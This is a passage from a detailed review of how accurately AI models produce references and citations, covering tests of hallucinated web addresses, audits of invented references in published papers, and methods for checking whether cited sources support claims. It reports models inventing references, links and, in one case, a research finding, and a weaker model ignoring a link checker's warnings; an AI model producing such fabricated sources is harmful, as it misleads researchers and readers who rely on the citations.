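| clibib during writing | 86.7% | 84.0% | not possible |
| clibib as a separate step | 92.5% | 87.2% | 94.9% |

The separate step raised the share of fully correct records from 50.9% to 78.3%. It introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been right, compared with 4.8% when the model used the tool during writing. It fully corrected 58% of the records with one or two wrong fields, but only 2 of the 14 substituted papers.

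Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the advantage to separating the search from the revision, so that the model does one thing at a time. But in the separate step, the program also appears to have used the web address or DOI that the researchers already had on file for the paper, whereas during writing, the model had to find the paper itself. Someone who knows only a title and an author might not get the same result, and with the right DOI they could export the record directly, without using the model.

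The researchers also built their answer key with the same Zotero service that clibib uses, so clibib's records might agree with the key even where both are wrong. To test this, they looked only at the three research fields where they had also consulted DBLP or PubMed. The gain there was slightly larger, at 9.8 points of field accuracy compared with 8.0 overall. This is reassuring, though those databases contained only about half of the papers originally sampled in the three research fields.

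### Links that lead nowhere

A reference with a web address seems easier to verify, since anyone can open the link. Rao and colleagues, the same two researchers with Eric Wong, tested the addresses that ten search-enabled models and deep research agents gave in answer to 100 research questions. They used three definitions:

- A non-resolving address returns an error or fails to connect. They made an exception for the code that means "access forbidden", because many publishers block automated visitors.
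- A stale address is non-resolving but has a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The page once existed and has since moved or disappeared.
- A hallucinated address is non-resolving and has no copy in the archive, so it probably never existed.

Between 5% and 18% of the web addresses did not resolve, depending on the system, and 3% to 13% were hallucinated. The table shows five of the ten systems, all of which are now old.

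| System | Addresses | Non-resolving | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Google's deep research agent gave about 113 web addresses per question, and about 15 of them showed no trace of ever having existed. OpenAI's gave 41, including one or two with no such trace. Google's agent still supplied more working links, about 92 per question compared with 37. Most of the OpenAI agent's broken links were stale, which suggests that it was citing pages from an outdated search index. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent cites only pages it has visited, while Google's may piece together addresses from patterns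 it has seen, but they couldn't inspect either system.

Rao and colleagues also conclude that deep research agents hallucinate addresses more often than ordinary models with search (10.7% against 4.8%). They compared only two agents, and the higher rate mostly reflects Google's, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent did better than most of the ordinary models.

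The remedy for a broken link depends on its cause. A fresher search index would reduce stale links, but not addresses that a model makes up.

In a larger test on 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields, the share of web addresses that did not resolve was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across fields, the share ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and for Claude it reached 17.4% in medicine. These addresses seem to come from the search tools' lists of pages, which can include pages that the answer never cited. If so, the figures measure the quality of the search results more than that of the models' citations.

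### Are these rates too high or too low?

The Wayback Machine doesn't have a copy of every page, so the method overestimates the hallucination rate. Suppose a text has 100 dead links, of which 60 are invented and 40 led to real pages that no longer exist. If the archive has copies of only 30 of those 40 pages, the method will count 30 links as stale and 70 as hallucinated.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that missing archive copies lead to over-counting, but they still describe their rates as conservative lower bounds. They also write that gaps in the archive can make a hallucinated address look stale. This is backwards, because a missing copy can only make a stale address look hallucinated.

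Their method has other flaws that could make the rates too low. Some sites display a page for any address, so an invented one can appear to work. Blocked pages are a bigger concern for scholarly references. In the larger test, between 7% and 17% of each model's addresses returned "access forbidden", mostly from academic publishers, and none of these counted as broken. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of them in an ordinary browser, 16% showed the page and nearly all the rest were still blocked. They treated the blocked ones as working because the site was running, but a publisher might block an address whether or not the article exists.

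With errors in both directions, the range of 3% to 13% is best read as an approximate estimate and not as a lower bound.

The checking program can also introduce errors. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical questions, the first check overstated the number of invented identifiers more than tenfold. The program sent too many requests, so the databases temporarily refused some of them, and the program recorded each refusal as a nonexistent paper. After the correction, only about 35 of 4,863 identifiers (0.7%) were invented. Most came from a single model, GLM-5.1, which sometimes supplied clinical trial numbers from memory.

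### Giving the model a link checker

Rao and colleagues also wrote a short program, urlhealth, that checks whether a web address works and, if it returns "page not found", whether the archive has a copy. They gave it to three models answering 435 of the expert questions, so the models could check their links and replace the bad ones before finishing.

| Non-resolving addresses | Without the checker | With the checker |
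|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement is large, but "below 1%" overstates it somewhat. A more detailed breakdown in the same paper lists 0.6% of GPT-5.1's addresses as dead and another 1.8% as probably hallucinated, or 2.4% in total. That breakdown may include addresses that the model proposed and later removed. The status of another 19.7% was unknown, usually because a site blocked the program. In a sample of GPT-5.1's unknown addresses from an earlier run, 11% were dead. If the same rate applied here, it would add about two percentage points to the total.

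The starting figures may also be too high for a fair comparison. If they cover every page the search returned, part of the drop comes from comparing a long list of results with a shorter list of chosen citations. GPT-5.1 had 46 web addresses per question in the original test and 11 with the checker.

A model that has the tool may still ignore its results. In one trial, GPT-5-nano, a weaker model, called the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 7.5% of its addresses still didn't work, including 48 that were probably invented. Removing bad links automatically would avoid this problem but leave some claims without a source.

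### Newer models

Several later tests suggest that broken links have become less common. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models as deep research agents. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the share of links that worked ranged from 94.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to nearly 100% (GPT-5.4), even though blocked pages counted as failures. The linked pages supported the claims they were cited for far less often.

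Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also put 1,000 of the users' prompts to newer models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3. They classified web addresses much as Rao and colleagues did and found that only 1% to 2% were hallucinated. At least 94% of the cited addresses came from search results, so the models had few opportunities to make one up. However, the users' questions were mostly everyday ones, and scholarly questions may be harder.

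Some of the addresses that Amani and colleagues classified as hallucinated were search results. A search engine is unlikely to return a page that never existed, so these were probably real pages that have since disappeared and were missed by the archive. This is further evidence that the method can overcount hallucinated addresses.

Claude Sonnet 5, released on 30 June 2026, appears to be the newest model in a published test of reference details. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer medical questions from 20 recent systematic reviews and list the relevant studies. They ran the test in July 2026, using the ordinary chat products with web search.

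| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies per answer | 12.3 | 15.8 | 3.9 |
| References with a wrong detail | 5.9% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| References to no real work | 23 in total | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the review's studies found | 37.0% | 63.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, 3.0% of the references to real studies had a wrong detail, compared with half of the records in the BibTeX study, but the rates are hard to compare because the tasks were very different. Liu and colleagues did not ask for a full record, so a model could give only a trial's name and year and leave out the volume, pages and DOI, where errors are most common. The models also chose which studies to cite and tended to pick larger trials, which may be easier to find and cite correctly. Researchers would need to repeat the BibTeX test on current models to show how much of the difference is real improvement.

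## How many invented references reach published papers?

In most collections of papers, well under 1% of references are invented, but the number has risen sharply since mid-2024. Two large audits from May 2026 give very different totals. One estimates 146,932 invented references in four collections in 2025 alone, while the other counts 4,046 in biomedical papers over about three years.

Both audits had to deal with false alarms. Suppose that 3 of every 1,000 references are invented, and that a program catches all three but wrongly flags the 1% of real works it can't find. It will flag about 13 references, 10 of them real. Existing tools can do much worse. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on three documents with 71 sound references and 33 faulty ones. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound references, and the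 one with the fewest false alarms missed 15 of the faulty ones.

### An estimate from 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured how much the share of untraceable references grew after chat models became common. They did not try to decide which individual references were invented. They studied 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025, taken from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

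1. Search for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This left 4.9% of references without a match.
2. Use GPT-4o-mini to remove entries that probably aren't academic works. This left 2.33%.
3. Extract the remaining titles again, since the program had garbled some, and repeat the search. This left 1.54%.
4. Search Google Scholar for the rest. A reference passes if there is a clear match or if several papers cite the same title.
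5. Subtract the share that was already untraceable before chat models, which was fairly stable through late 2022.

Suppose that 1.0% of references were untraceable in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025. Out of a million references from 2025, 14,000 would be untraceable, and the 4,000 above the 2021 rate would count as invented, though it would be impossible to tell which ones they were.

| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
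|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics, computer science) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedicine) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The last number seems to be scaled up to the whole archive, because the sample averages fewer than 300,000 references a month, and 0.27% of that is only about 800. The data also end in August, so the total for 2025 is based on the assumption that the trend continued until December.

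Subtracting the baseline removes ordinary citation mistakes if they stayed about as common as before. It does not separate the effect of chat models from the effects of other changes after 2022, such as changes in the activity of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. Zhao and colleagues link invented references to chat models with evidence that arXiv subfields with more signs of AI writing also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44). They found the same pattern in individual papers.

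They consider their estimate conservative because they checked only titles, so a reference with a real title but invented authors counts as real. The fourth step can also miss an invented work once several papers have cited it, and they found a growing number of such entries in Google Scholar. But databases may lack some of the newest real works, which would raise the estimate.

### A count of 4,046

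Maxim Topaz and colleagues, who later ran the test of 26 models on biomedical references described above, published the other audit in *The Lancet*. It covers 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. The team checked only the 97.1 million of the papers' 125.6 million references that had a PubMed number, according to HealthDay.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a program compared each reference with the record under its PubMed number. After filtering out likely false alarms, the program searched for the remaining mismatched references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. For example, suppose a reference to an article on street trees had a PubMed number that led to a paper on asthma. The reference would count as fabricated if no database had the street-tree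 article; otherwise, only the number was wrong.

The program's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references it flagged as fabricated were not. If that rate applies to the final count, about 360 of the 4,046 were flagged by mistake. The team did not estimate how many fabrications the program missed, a limit noted in Practical Neurology.

The fabricated references appeared in 2,810 papers. In 2023, only one paper in 2,828 had at least one. Two years later it was one in 458, and by early 2026 one in 277.

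This method can show that a work doesn't exist, but not who or what invented it. Topaz and colleagues list paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes. In one case that looked like a paper mill, two authors published 11 papers in a single surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total.

The team also argues that chat models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023 and papers take 100 to 200 days to publish, so the effect should appear from mid-2024. These dates match only roughly, since 200 days after ChatGPT's release is June 2023, about a year earlier. Zhao and colleagues also found the steepest rise from mid-2024. They suggest that the rise lagged behind the spread of AI writing because models did not gain search and research features that gather references automatically until later.

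### Why do the totals differ so much?

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Collections | Three preprint servers and PubMed Central | PubMed Central |
| Period of the total | 2025 | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| References checked | Nearly all academic ones | Only those with a PubMed number |
| Result | Estimated excess over a baseline, scaled up | Count of individual references |
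| Total | 146,932 | 4,046 |

The difference in collections can't be the whole explanation, because the two audits also disagree widely about PubMed Central. At the end of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers and checked about 39.3 references per paper.

> 51.3 ÷ (10,000 × 39.3) ≈ 0.013% of references

Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same archive in August 2025 is 0.27%, about 20 times as high.

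The PubMed numbers probably explain much of the gap. A work that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so the *Lancet* audit could detect an invented reference only if it carried another paper's number. Most invented references would then be among the 28.5 million that the team left out. About 1% of those would have to be invented to account for the gap, which is plausible. The 4,046 is therefore best read as a minimum, and the 146,932 as an uncertain estimate of the total.

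A third analysis also suggests that the *Lancet* count is low. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), the company Grounded AI scanned about 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, and *Nature*'s journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference that seemed to lead to no real work, 22 had only real references, and 13 were unclear. Even if all the unchecked publications had no invented references, 1.6% of the sample would be affected, about seven times the *Lancet* share for that year. However, the sample covered all subjects, not just biomedicine.

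### Why are these rates so far below those in tests?

Even the highest rate in the table of collections, 1.91%, is far below the 10% or more in the tests without web search described earlier. Zhao and colleagues argue that test rates are probably an upper bound on the rate in print, because a test takes the model's answer as it comes, whereas an author may notice and remove a false reference. Leaving aside other sources of fabrication, the relation is roughly:

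> invented share in print = share of references taken from a model × share of those that are invented × share of the invented ones that nobody catches

Suppose authors take 10% of their references from a model that invents 20% of them, and nobody catches 15% of the inventions. Invented references then make up 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.3% of references in print. Now suppose a new model invents only 5%, but authors trust it more and take 40% of their references from it. The rate in print is still 0.3%, although the new model invents references a quarter as often. A test measures only how often a model invents references, so it can't predict the rate in print. In Zhao and colleagues' data, that rate kept rising through August 2025 even though models were improving and gaining web search.

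The averages easily satisfy the bound, but this doesn't show that authors check their references carefully. If most references never came from a model, the rate of invented references in print would be low even if nobody checked.

The argument can also fail in particular cases. Topaz and colleagues checked 30 references in one 2025 paper on urinary surgery and found that 18 were fabricated, a higher share than many models produce in tests. Tests of the newest models are also a poor guide to papers written with older ones. In the medical test from July 2026 described earlier, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search invented no references, but papers already in print do contain invented references, so zero is not an upper bound for them. The argument works only if the test uses the same models, settings and subjects as the papers' authors did.

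In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of researchers copied BibTeX records without checking them, and 44.4% chose to do nothing about a suspicious reference. Checking doesn't always catch errors, either. Naddaf and Quill describe a dental paper that cited a distorted version of a real preprint, with the wrong journal and a DOI that didn't lead to the preprint. A co-author said the team had reviewed and verified all of ChatGPT's suggestions, but that this one had slipped in during drafting.

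### Who and what is most affected?

Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates in the social sciences and computer science, and in papers with one or a few authors. They also compared papers containing untraceable references with others from the same field and time. In the papers with untraceable references, the last author, often the senior member of a team, had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 in the arXiv group, 73% fewer in the SSRN group and 27% fewer in the PubMed Central group. Less experienced researchers may use chat models more and may be less likely to notice that a reference is false.

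In the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two invented references. Review articles had 16.7 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types, but reviews usually cite more works, so their rate per reference may be no higher.

Real researchers named in invented references tend to be prominent. Zhao and colleagues found that they had 68.8% more publications than the authors in comparable real references.

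### Do moderators and reviewers catch them?

arXiv's moderators screen preprints before posting them, although they do not systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But moderators accept far more papers than they reject, and an estimated 78.8% of the invented references got through.

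Journals rarely remove invented references from the papers they publish. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The study leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so it doesn't measure everything reviewers catch. Grounded AI's chief executive told *Nature* that the company's tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers, though the company sells the tool and some of the flags are false alarms. The two findings are compatible if journals reject many bad manuscripts but rarely correct the references in those they accept.

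Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the *Lancet* audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

### The NeurIPS 2025 papers

NeurIPS is one of the leading AI conferences, and at least three reviewers read each paper. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells a reference checker, published an audit of 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 references that the checker flagged as invented and a person confirmed. It gives the number of affected papers as both 51 and 53, or about 1.1% of those scanned. The company says it found hundreds of invented references, so this share is a minimum.

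Some of the 100 references are clearly invented, such as those to papers by "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname". One paper had at least 13 of the 100. The audit's definition also covers references to real works if they contain a mistake that is common in AI output and rare in human writing, such as adding or dropping authors. It excludes misspellings and dead links. One listed reference is to a real paper, but it omits two authors, adds another and gives the wrong conference. The definition rests on a judgment about what mistakes people make, and one research team has since supplied the real work it meant to cite.

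The NeurIPS board responded that such references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). It noted that an author might have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference.

Other conferences now check references. ICLR (2026) had at least three people review every paper its program flagged, partly because the program wrongly flagged real works cited under translated titles. ICLR rejected every paper confirmed to contain invented references. At the language-processing conference ACL 2026, reviewers caught many nonexistent references, but final checks found more in over 100 accepted papers, which ACL then rejected.

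### arXiv's one-year suspension

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that authors could face a one-year ban for submitting unchecked AI output. 404 Media reports that there must be "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check it, such as invented references, leftover remarks from the model or placeholder data. The librarian Aaron Tay points out that Dietterich announced this in a thread on X rather than on a formal arXiv page.

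arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave more detail to CERN Courier (2026) in July. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection program and through complaints from readers. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. After the year, authors can ask for reinstatement, and some must first submit work that has passed peer review. Typically, the restriction ends after three such submissions. Sigurðsson describes the policy as enforcement of existing rules and not as a new one.

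Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. Zhao and colleagues' data end nine months before the announcement, so they can't show whether the ban has made a difference.

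## Does the cited source support the sentence?

Sam Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. Claude replied that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops on environmental change with community groups in Manchester and Bristol and analysed the poems. They did not study memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper.

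The paper exists, so a check of the reference would have found only that Claude had wrongly dated it 2019. Illingworth noticed the invented finding because he knew the paper, but anyone else would have had to open it and look for the claim.

Evaluators check whether the cited sources support the sentences for hundreds or thousands of citations at a time. In tests from 2026, the leading commercial models nearly always cited real pages on the right topic, but these pages fully supported the claims in a third to four fifths of cases, depending on the model and how the evaluators judged support.

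### Checking a citation

The procedure has four steps.

1. Split the text into claims. Most tests treat each sentence as one claim, although a sentence can contain several.
2. Pair each claim with the sources cited for it.
3. Fetch each source and find the relevant passage.
4. Judge whether the passage supports all of the claim, part of it or none of it.

Suppose a text contains the sentence "Street trees lower afternoon air temperature by two degrees in mid-sized cities." An article reporting this result fully supports the sentence. An article reporting the same drop in a capital partially supports it, and a survey of what residents think of trees does not support it.

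The second step is difficult because it is often unclear how much text a citation covers. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences and a single citation at the end, and the source supports only the last sentence. The program that Onweller and colleagues used would apply the citation to all three sentences and find support for only one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, applied each citation only to the nearest claim. Their program would find full support for the last sentence and count the other two as uncited.

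Evaluators must also decide which sentences need a source. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) required a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". That rule is too strict for a research proposal, where many sentences describe what the researchers plan to do.

### Citation recall and citation precision

In April 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang defined two measures of citation support and had people apply them. A month later, Gao, Yen and colleagues automated both measures in the ALCE benchmark (*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, 2023).

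- Citation recall is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their cited sources taken together. A sentence with no citation counts as unsupported.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their sentence. In ALCE, a citation counts only if its sentence has full support. It doesn't count if it is irrelevant, meaning that it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations still can without it.

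Here is an example with four sentences and five citations.

| Sentence | What the sources found | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streets with more trees are cooler on summer afternoons (A, B). | A found this. B found that residents like trees. | Yes | A |
| Trees cool the air by two degrees and the pavement by ten (C, D). | C measured the air and D the pavement. | Yes | C and D |
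| Poorer districts have fewer trees and get less cooling (E). | E counted trees but did not measure cooling. | No | None |
| New trees would help poorer districts most. | No source | No | None |

> citation recall = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50
>
> citation precision = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60

Under ALCE's rule, adding a good source can lower precision. Suppose the second sentence also cites F, another article that reports air measurements. C and F support the same half of the sentence, so either could be removed without losing support, and the rule counts both as irrelevant. Precision falls from 0.60 to 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. Under Liu, Zhang and Liang's rule, sources that each give partial support all count if they give full support together, so precision would rise to 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for partial support.

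The verifier was a program trained to decide whether one text implies another. It matched human judgments 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision.

A model can also score well on both measures without writing anything useful. Gao and colleagues showed that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the first passage it retrieved and citing it. Citation scores are therefore of little use without a separate check that the text does what the brief asks.

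### Five verifiers, one set of citations

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the verifiers themselves. Four open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families answered questions that require several scientific papers, either without retrieval or within OpenScholar or PaperQA2, two systems that read papers and write cited answers. Five verifiers then judged the citations. The share they called unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

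The two ends of that range seem to come from different systems, but the gap is almost as wide when different models check the same citations. Out of 300 citations, AttrScore (a small model trained to check citations) rejected 4.3%, GPT-4o 6.7%, and DeBERTa-NLI (a small model trained to tell whether one text implies another) 17.7%.

Goo and colleagues measured how strict each verifier was using 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had already labelled. In this table, recall means the verifier's own recall, not the citation recall defined above.

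| Verifier | Good citations accepted (recall) | Bad citations caught (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

A strict verifier catches more bad citations, but it also rejects more good ones. As in the audits of published papers, even a small rate of false alarms can raise the total a lot, because most citations are good:

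> reported rate = share of bad citations × share of those caught + share of good citations × share of those rejected

Suppose 5% of citations are unsupported. A lenient verifier accepts 98% of the supported citations and catches 60% of the unsupported ones. A strict verifier accepts 88% and catches 95%.

> lenient: 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.049, or 4.9%
>
> strict: 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.12 = 0.1615, or 16.2%

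In a set of 2,000 citations, 100 would be bad. The lenient verifier would flag 98 citations, 60 of them bad and 38 good. The share it flags is close to the true share of bad citations only because its 38 false alarms nearly offset the 40 bad citations it misses. The strict verifier would flag 323 citations, including 95 of the 100 bad ones, but the other 228, about seven in ten of its flags, would be false alarms.

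If evaluators knew how often a verifier makes each kind of mistake, they could calculate the true rate of unsupported citations. For the strict verifier, the calculation gives (0.1615 − 0.12) ÷ (0.95 − 0.12) = 0.05. But the error rates would have to come from the same kind of text, and those in the table of verifiers do not apply to the models' answers. DeBERTa-NLI rejected 75% of the good citations in the labelled pairs. If it had done the same with the models' answers, it would have flagged well over half of the 300 citations, but it flagged 17.7%. The good citations in those answers must have been much easier to accept, perhaps because the models stayed close to the wording of their sources.

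The verifiers also disagreed about which citations to flag. Goo and colleagues measured their agreement by doubling the number of citations that both flagged, then dividing by their combined number of flags. A score of 1 would mean they flagged exactly the same citations. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Pair of verifiers | Flags from each | Flagged by both | Agreement on flags |
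|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and DeBERTa-NLI | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 |
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 |
| DeBERTa-NLI and GPT-4o | 53 and 20 | 11 | 0.30 |

Goo and colleagues conclude that no single set of flags is trustworthy. Agreement between AttrScore and DeBERTa-NLI is low mostly because DeBERTa-NLI flagged many more citations. It flagged 9 of the 13 citations AttrScore flagged, but agreement would have been only 0.39 even if it had flagged all 13. AttrScore and GPT-4o disagree more seriously, because they flagged similar numbers of citations but had only five in common. All three agreement figures are imprecise because there were so few flags. Nobody labelled the 300 citations by hand, so it is unknown which verifier was right.

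### Setting the threshold with human labels

The verifiers differ in strictness mostly because they set different thresholds. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI can each score how likely a passage is to support a claim. Given one good and one bad citation from the labelled pairs, each would score the good one higher 87% to 90% of the time. Goo and colleagues therefore keep the verifier's score but choose their own threshold, using a method called split conformal prediction.

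1. Collect citations that people have labelled as unsupported, and have the verifier score them.
2. Choose α, the share of bad citations that one is willing to miss.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold τ:

> τ = the k-th lowest score, where k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here n is the number of labelled bad citations. In new text, the system flags every citation that scores τ or lower so that a person can review it.

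With 99 labelled citations and α = 0.10, k is 100 × 0.90 = 90, so τ is the 90th lowest score. A new bad citation brings the number of scores to 100. If it is like the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, where the system would flag it.

The system is guaranteed to catch at least 90% of bad citations on average, however poor the verifier is, though a poor verifier will flag more good citations. The average is over many possible sets of labelled citations, so the rate with any one set may be lower.

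It also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new bad citations resemble the labelled ones as if all of them came from the same pool in random order. Goo and colleagues show that a threshold can miss most bad citations when this assumption fails. They first set the threshold using passages from the right paper that had nothing to do with the claim. These passages scored 0.20 on average, and a threshold of 0.42 caught 90% of them. The same threshold caught only 37% of 71 harder cases, in which the passage was on topic but contradicted the claim. Those cases scored 0.50 on average.

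Raising the threshold to 0.83 brought the figure back to 90%, but the system then flagged about 46% of all citations in the models' answers, compared with 2.5% to 6.1% at the lower threshold. Real mistakes are probably easier to detect than these 71, so the share it would have to flag in practice should be somewhere in between.

Goo and colleagues advise users to label at least 200 flagged citations from the system they want to check. But only citations with low scores are flagged, so the sample would miss bad citations with higher scores, and the new threshold would be too low. A random sample avoids this but takes more work. If 5% of citations are bad, users would have to label about 4,000 to find 200 bad ones. A smaller set can still work. With 25 labelled bad citations, the method caught 92% of bad citations on average, against a target of 90%.

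### Commercial models in 2026

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller et al., May 2026) has the broadest comparison of commercial models. It tested the links and used an LLM judge to assess whether each cited page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the facts.

| Model | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 58.8% |
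| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More searching made the citations less accurate. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls (searches and similar actions), the cited pages supported 78.6% of its claims. With 150 tool calls, they supported 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. The researchers do not say how many citations each percentage covers, and a report written after two tool calls may have very few.

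Several of their rules push the scores down. A claim gets no credit if the judge is uncertain or finds only partial support. A single citation at the end of a paragraph has to support every uncited sentence before it, which penalises models that cite once per paragraph. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

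Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave 14 models a stricter task in September 2026. The models answered 222 questions about heart disease, blood pressure and diabetes using sections of clinical guidelines, and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A judge (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) saw only the claim, the question and the quotation. Its judgments matched those of two of the study's authors about as closely as the two authors' judgments matched each other.

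| Share of all claims | Quotation supports every detail | Quotation supports at least part | Every detail, after a search for more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 98.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 99.8% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.1% | 97.7% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.4% | 93.6% | 86.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 97.3% | 88.4% |

All five models look excellent if partial support counts, but three of them fail on more than 60% of claims if only full support counts. Usually, the quotation lacked a detail that was in the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation didn't include the twelfth week.

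As the last column shows, when the judge searched the guideline sections the model had received, it found full support for most of the incomplete claims. Claude Opus 5 had therefore invented much less than its 37.1% suggests, but it often quoted too little for a reader to check the claim. It also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, but it did worse even on sentences of similar length. Most models improved when Zhang and colleagues told them the quotation had to support every point.

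The two studies rank the companies differently. A Claude model did best when the judge could use the whole page, while newer Claude models did poorly when the judge saw only a short quotation. The models and subjects also differ, so the amount of text the judge saw is only one possible reason for the different rankings.

Quotations make checking easier because a program can search for the exact words. In the November 2026 test on the Spanish plume, Al Kalbani and colleagues asked three tools to list a quotation and page number for each of 102 articles.

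| Tool | Quotations | Word for word | On the page given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 101 | 101 | 98 |
| NotebookLM (Gemini 3.5) | 101 | 94 | 42 |

NotebookLM also used two quotations in its review of the articles, and both had errors. It attributed one quoted sentence to a published article, but the words came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

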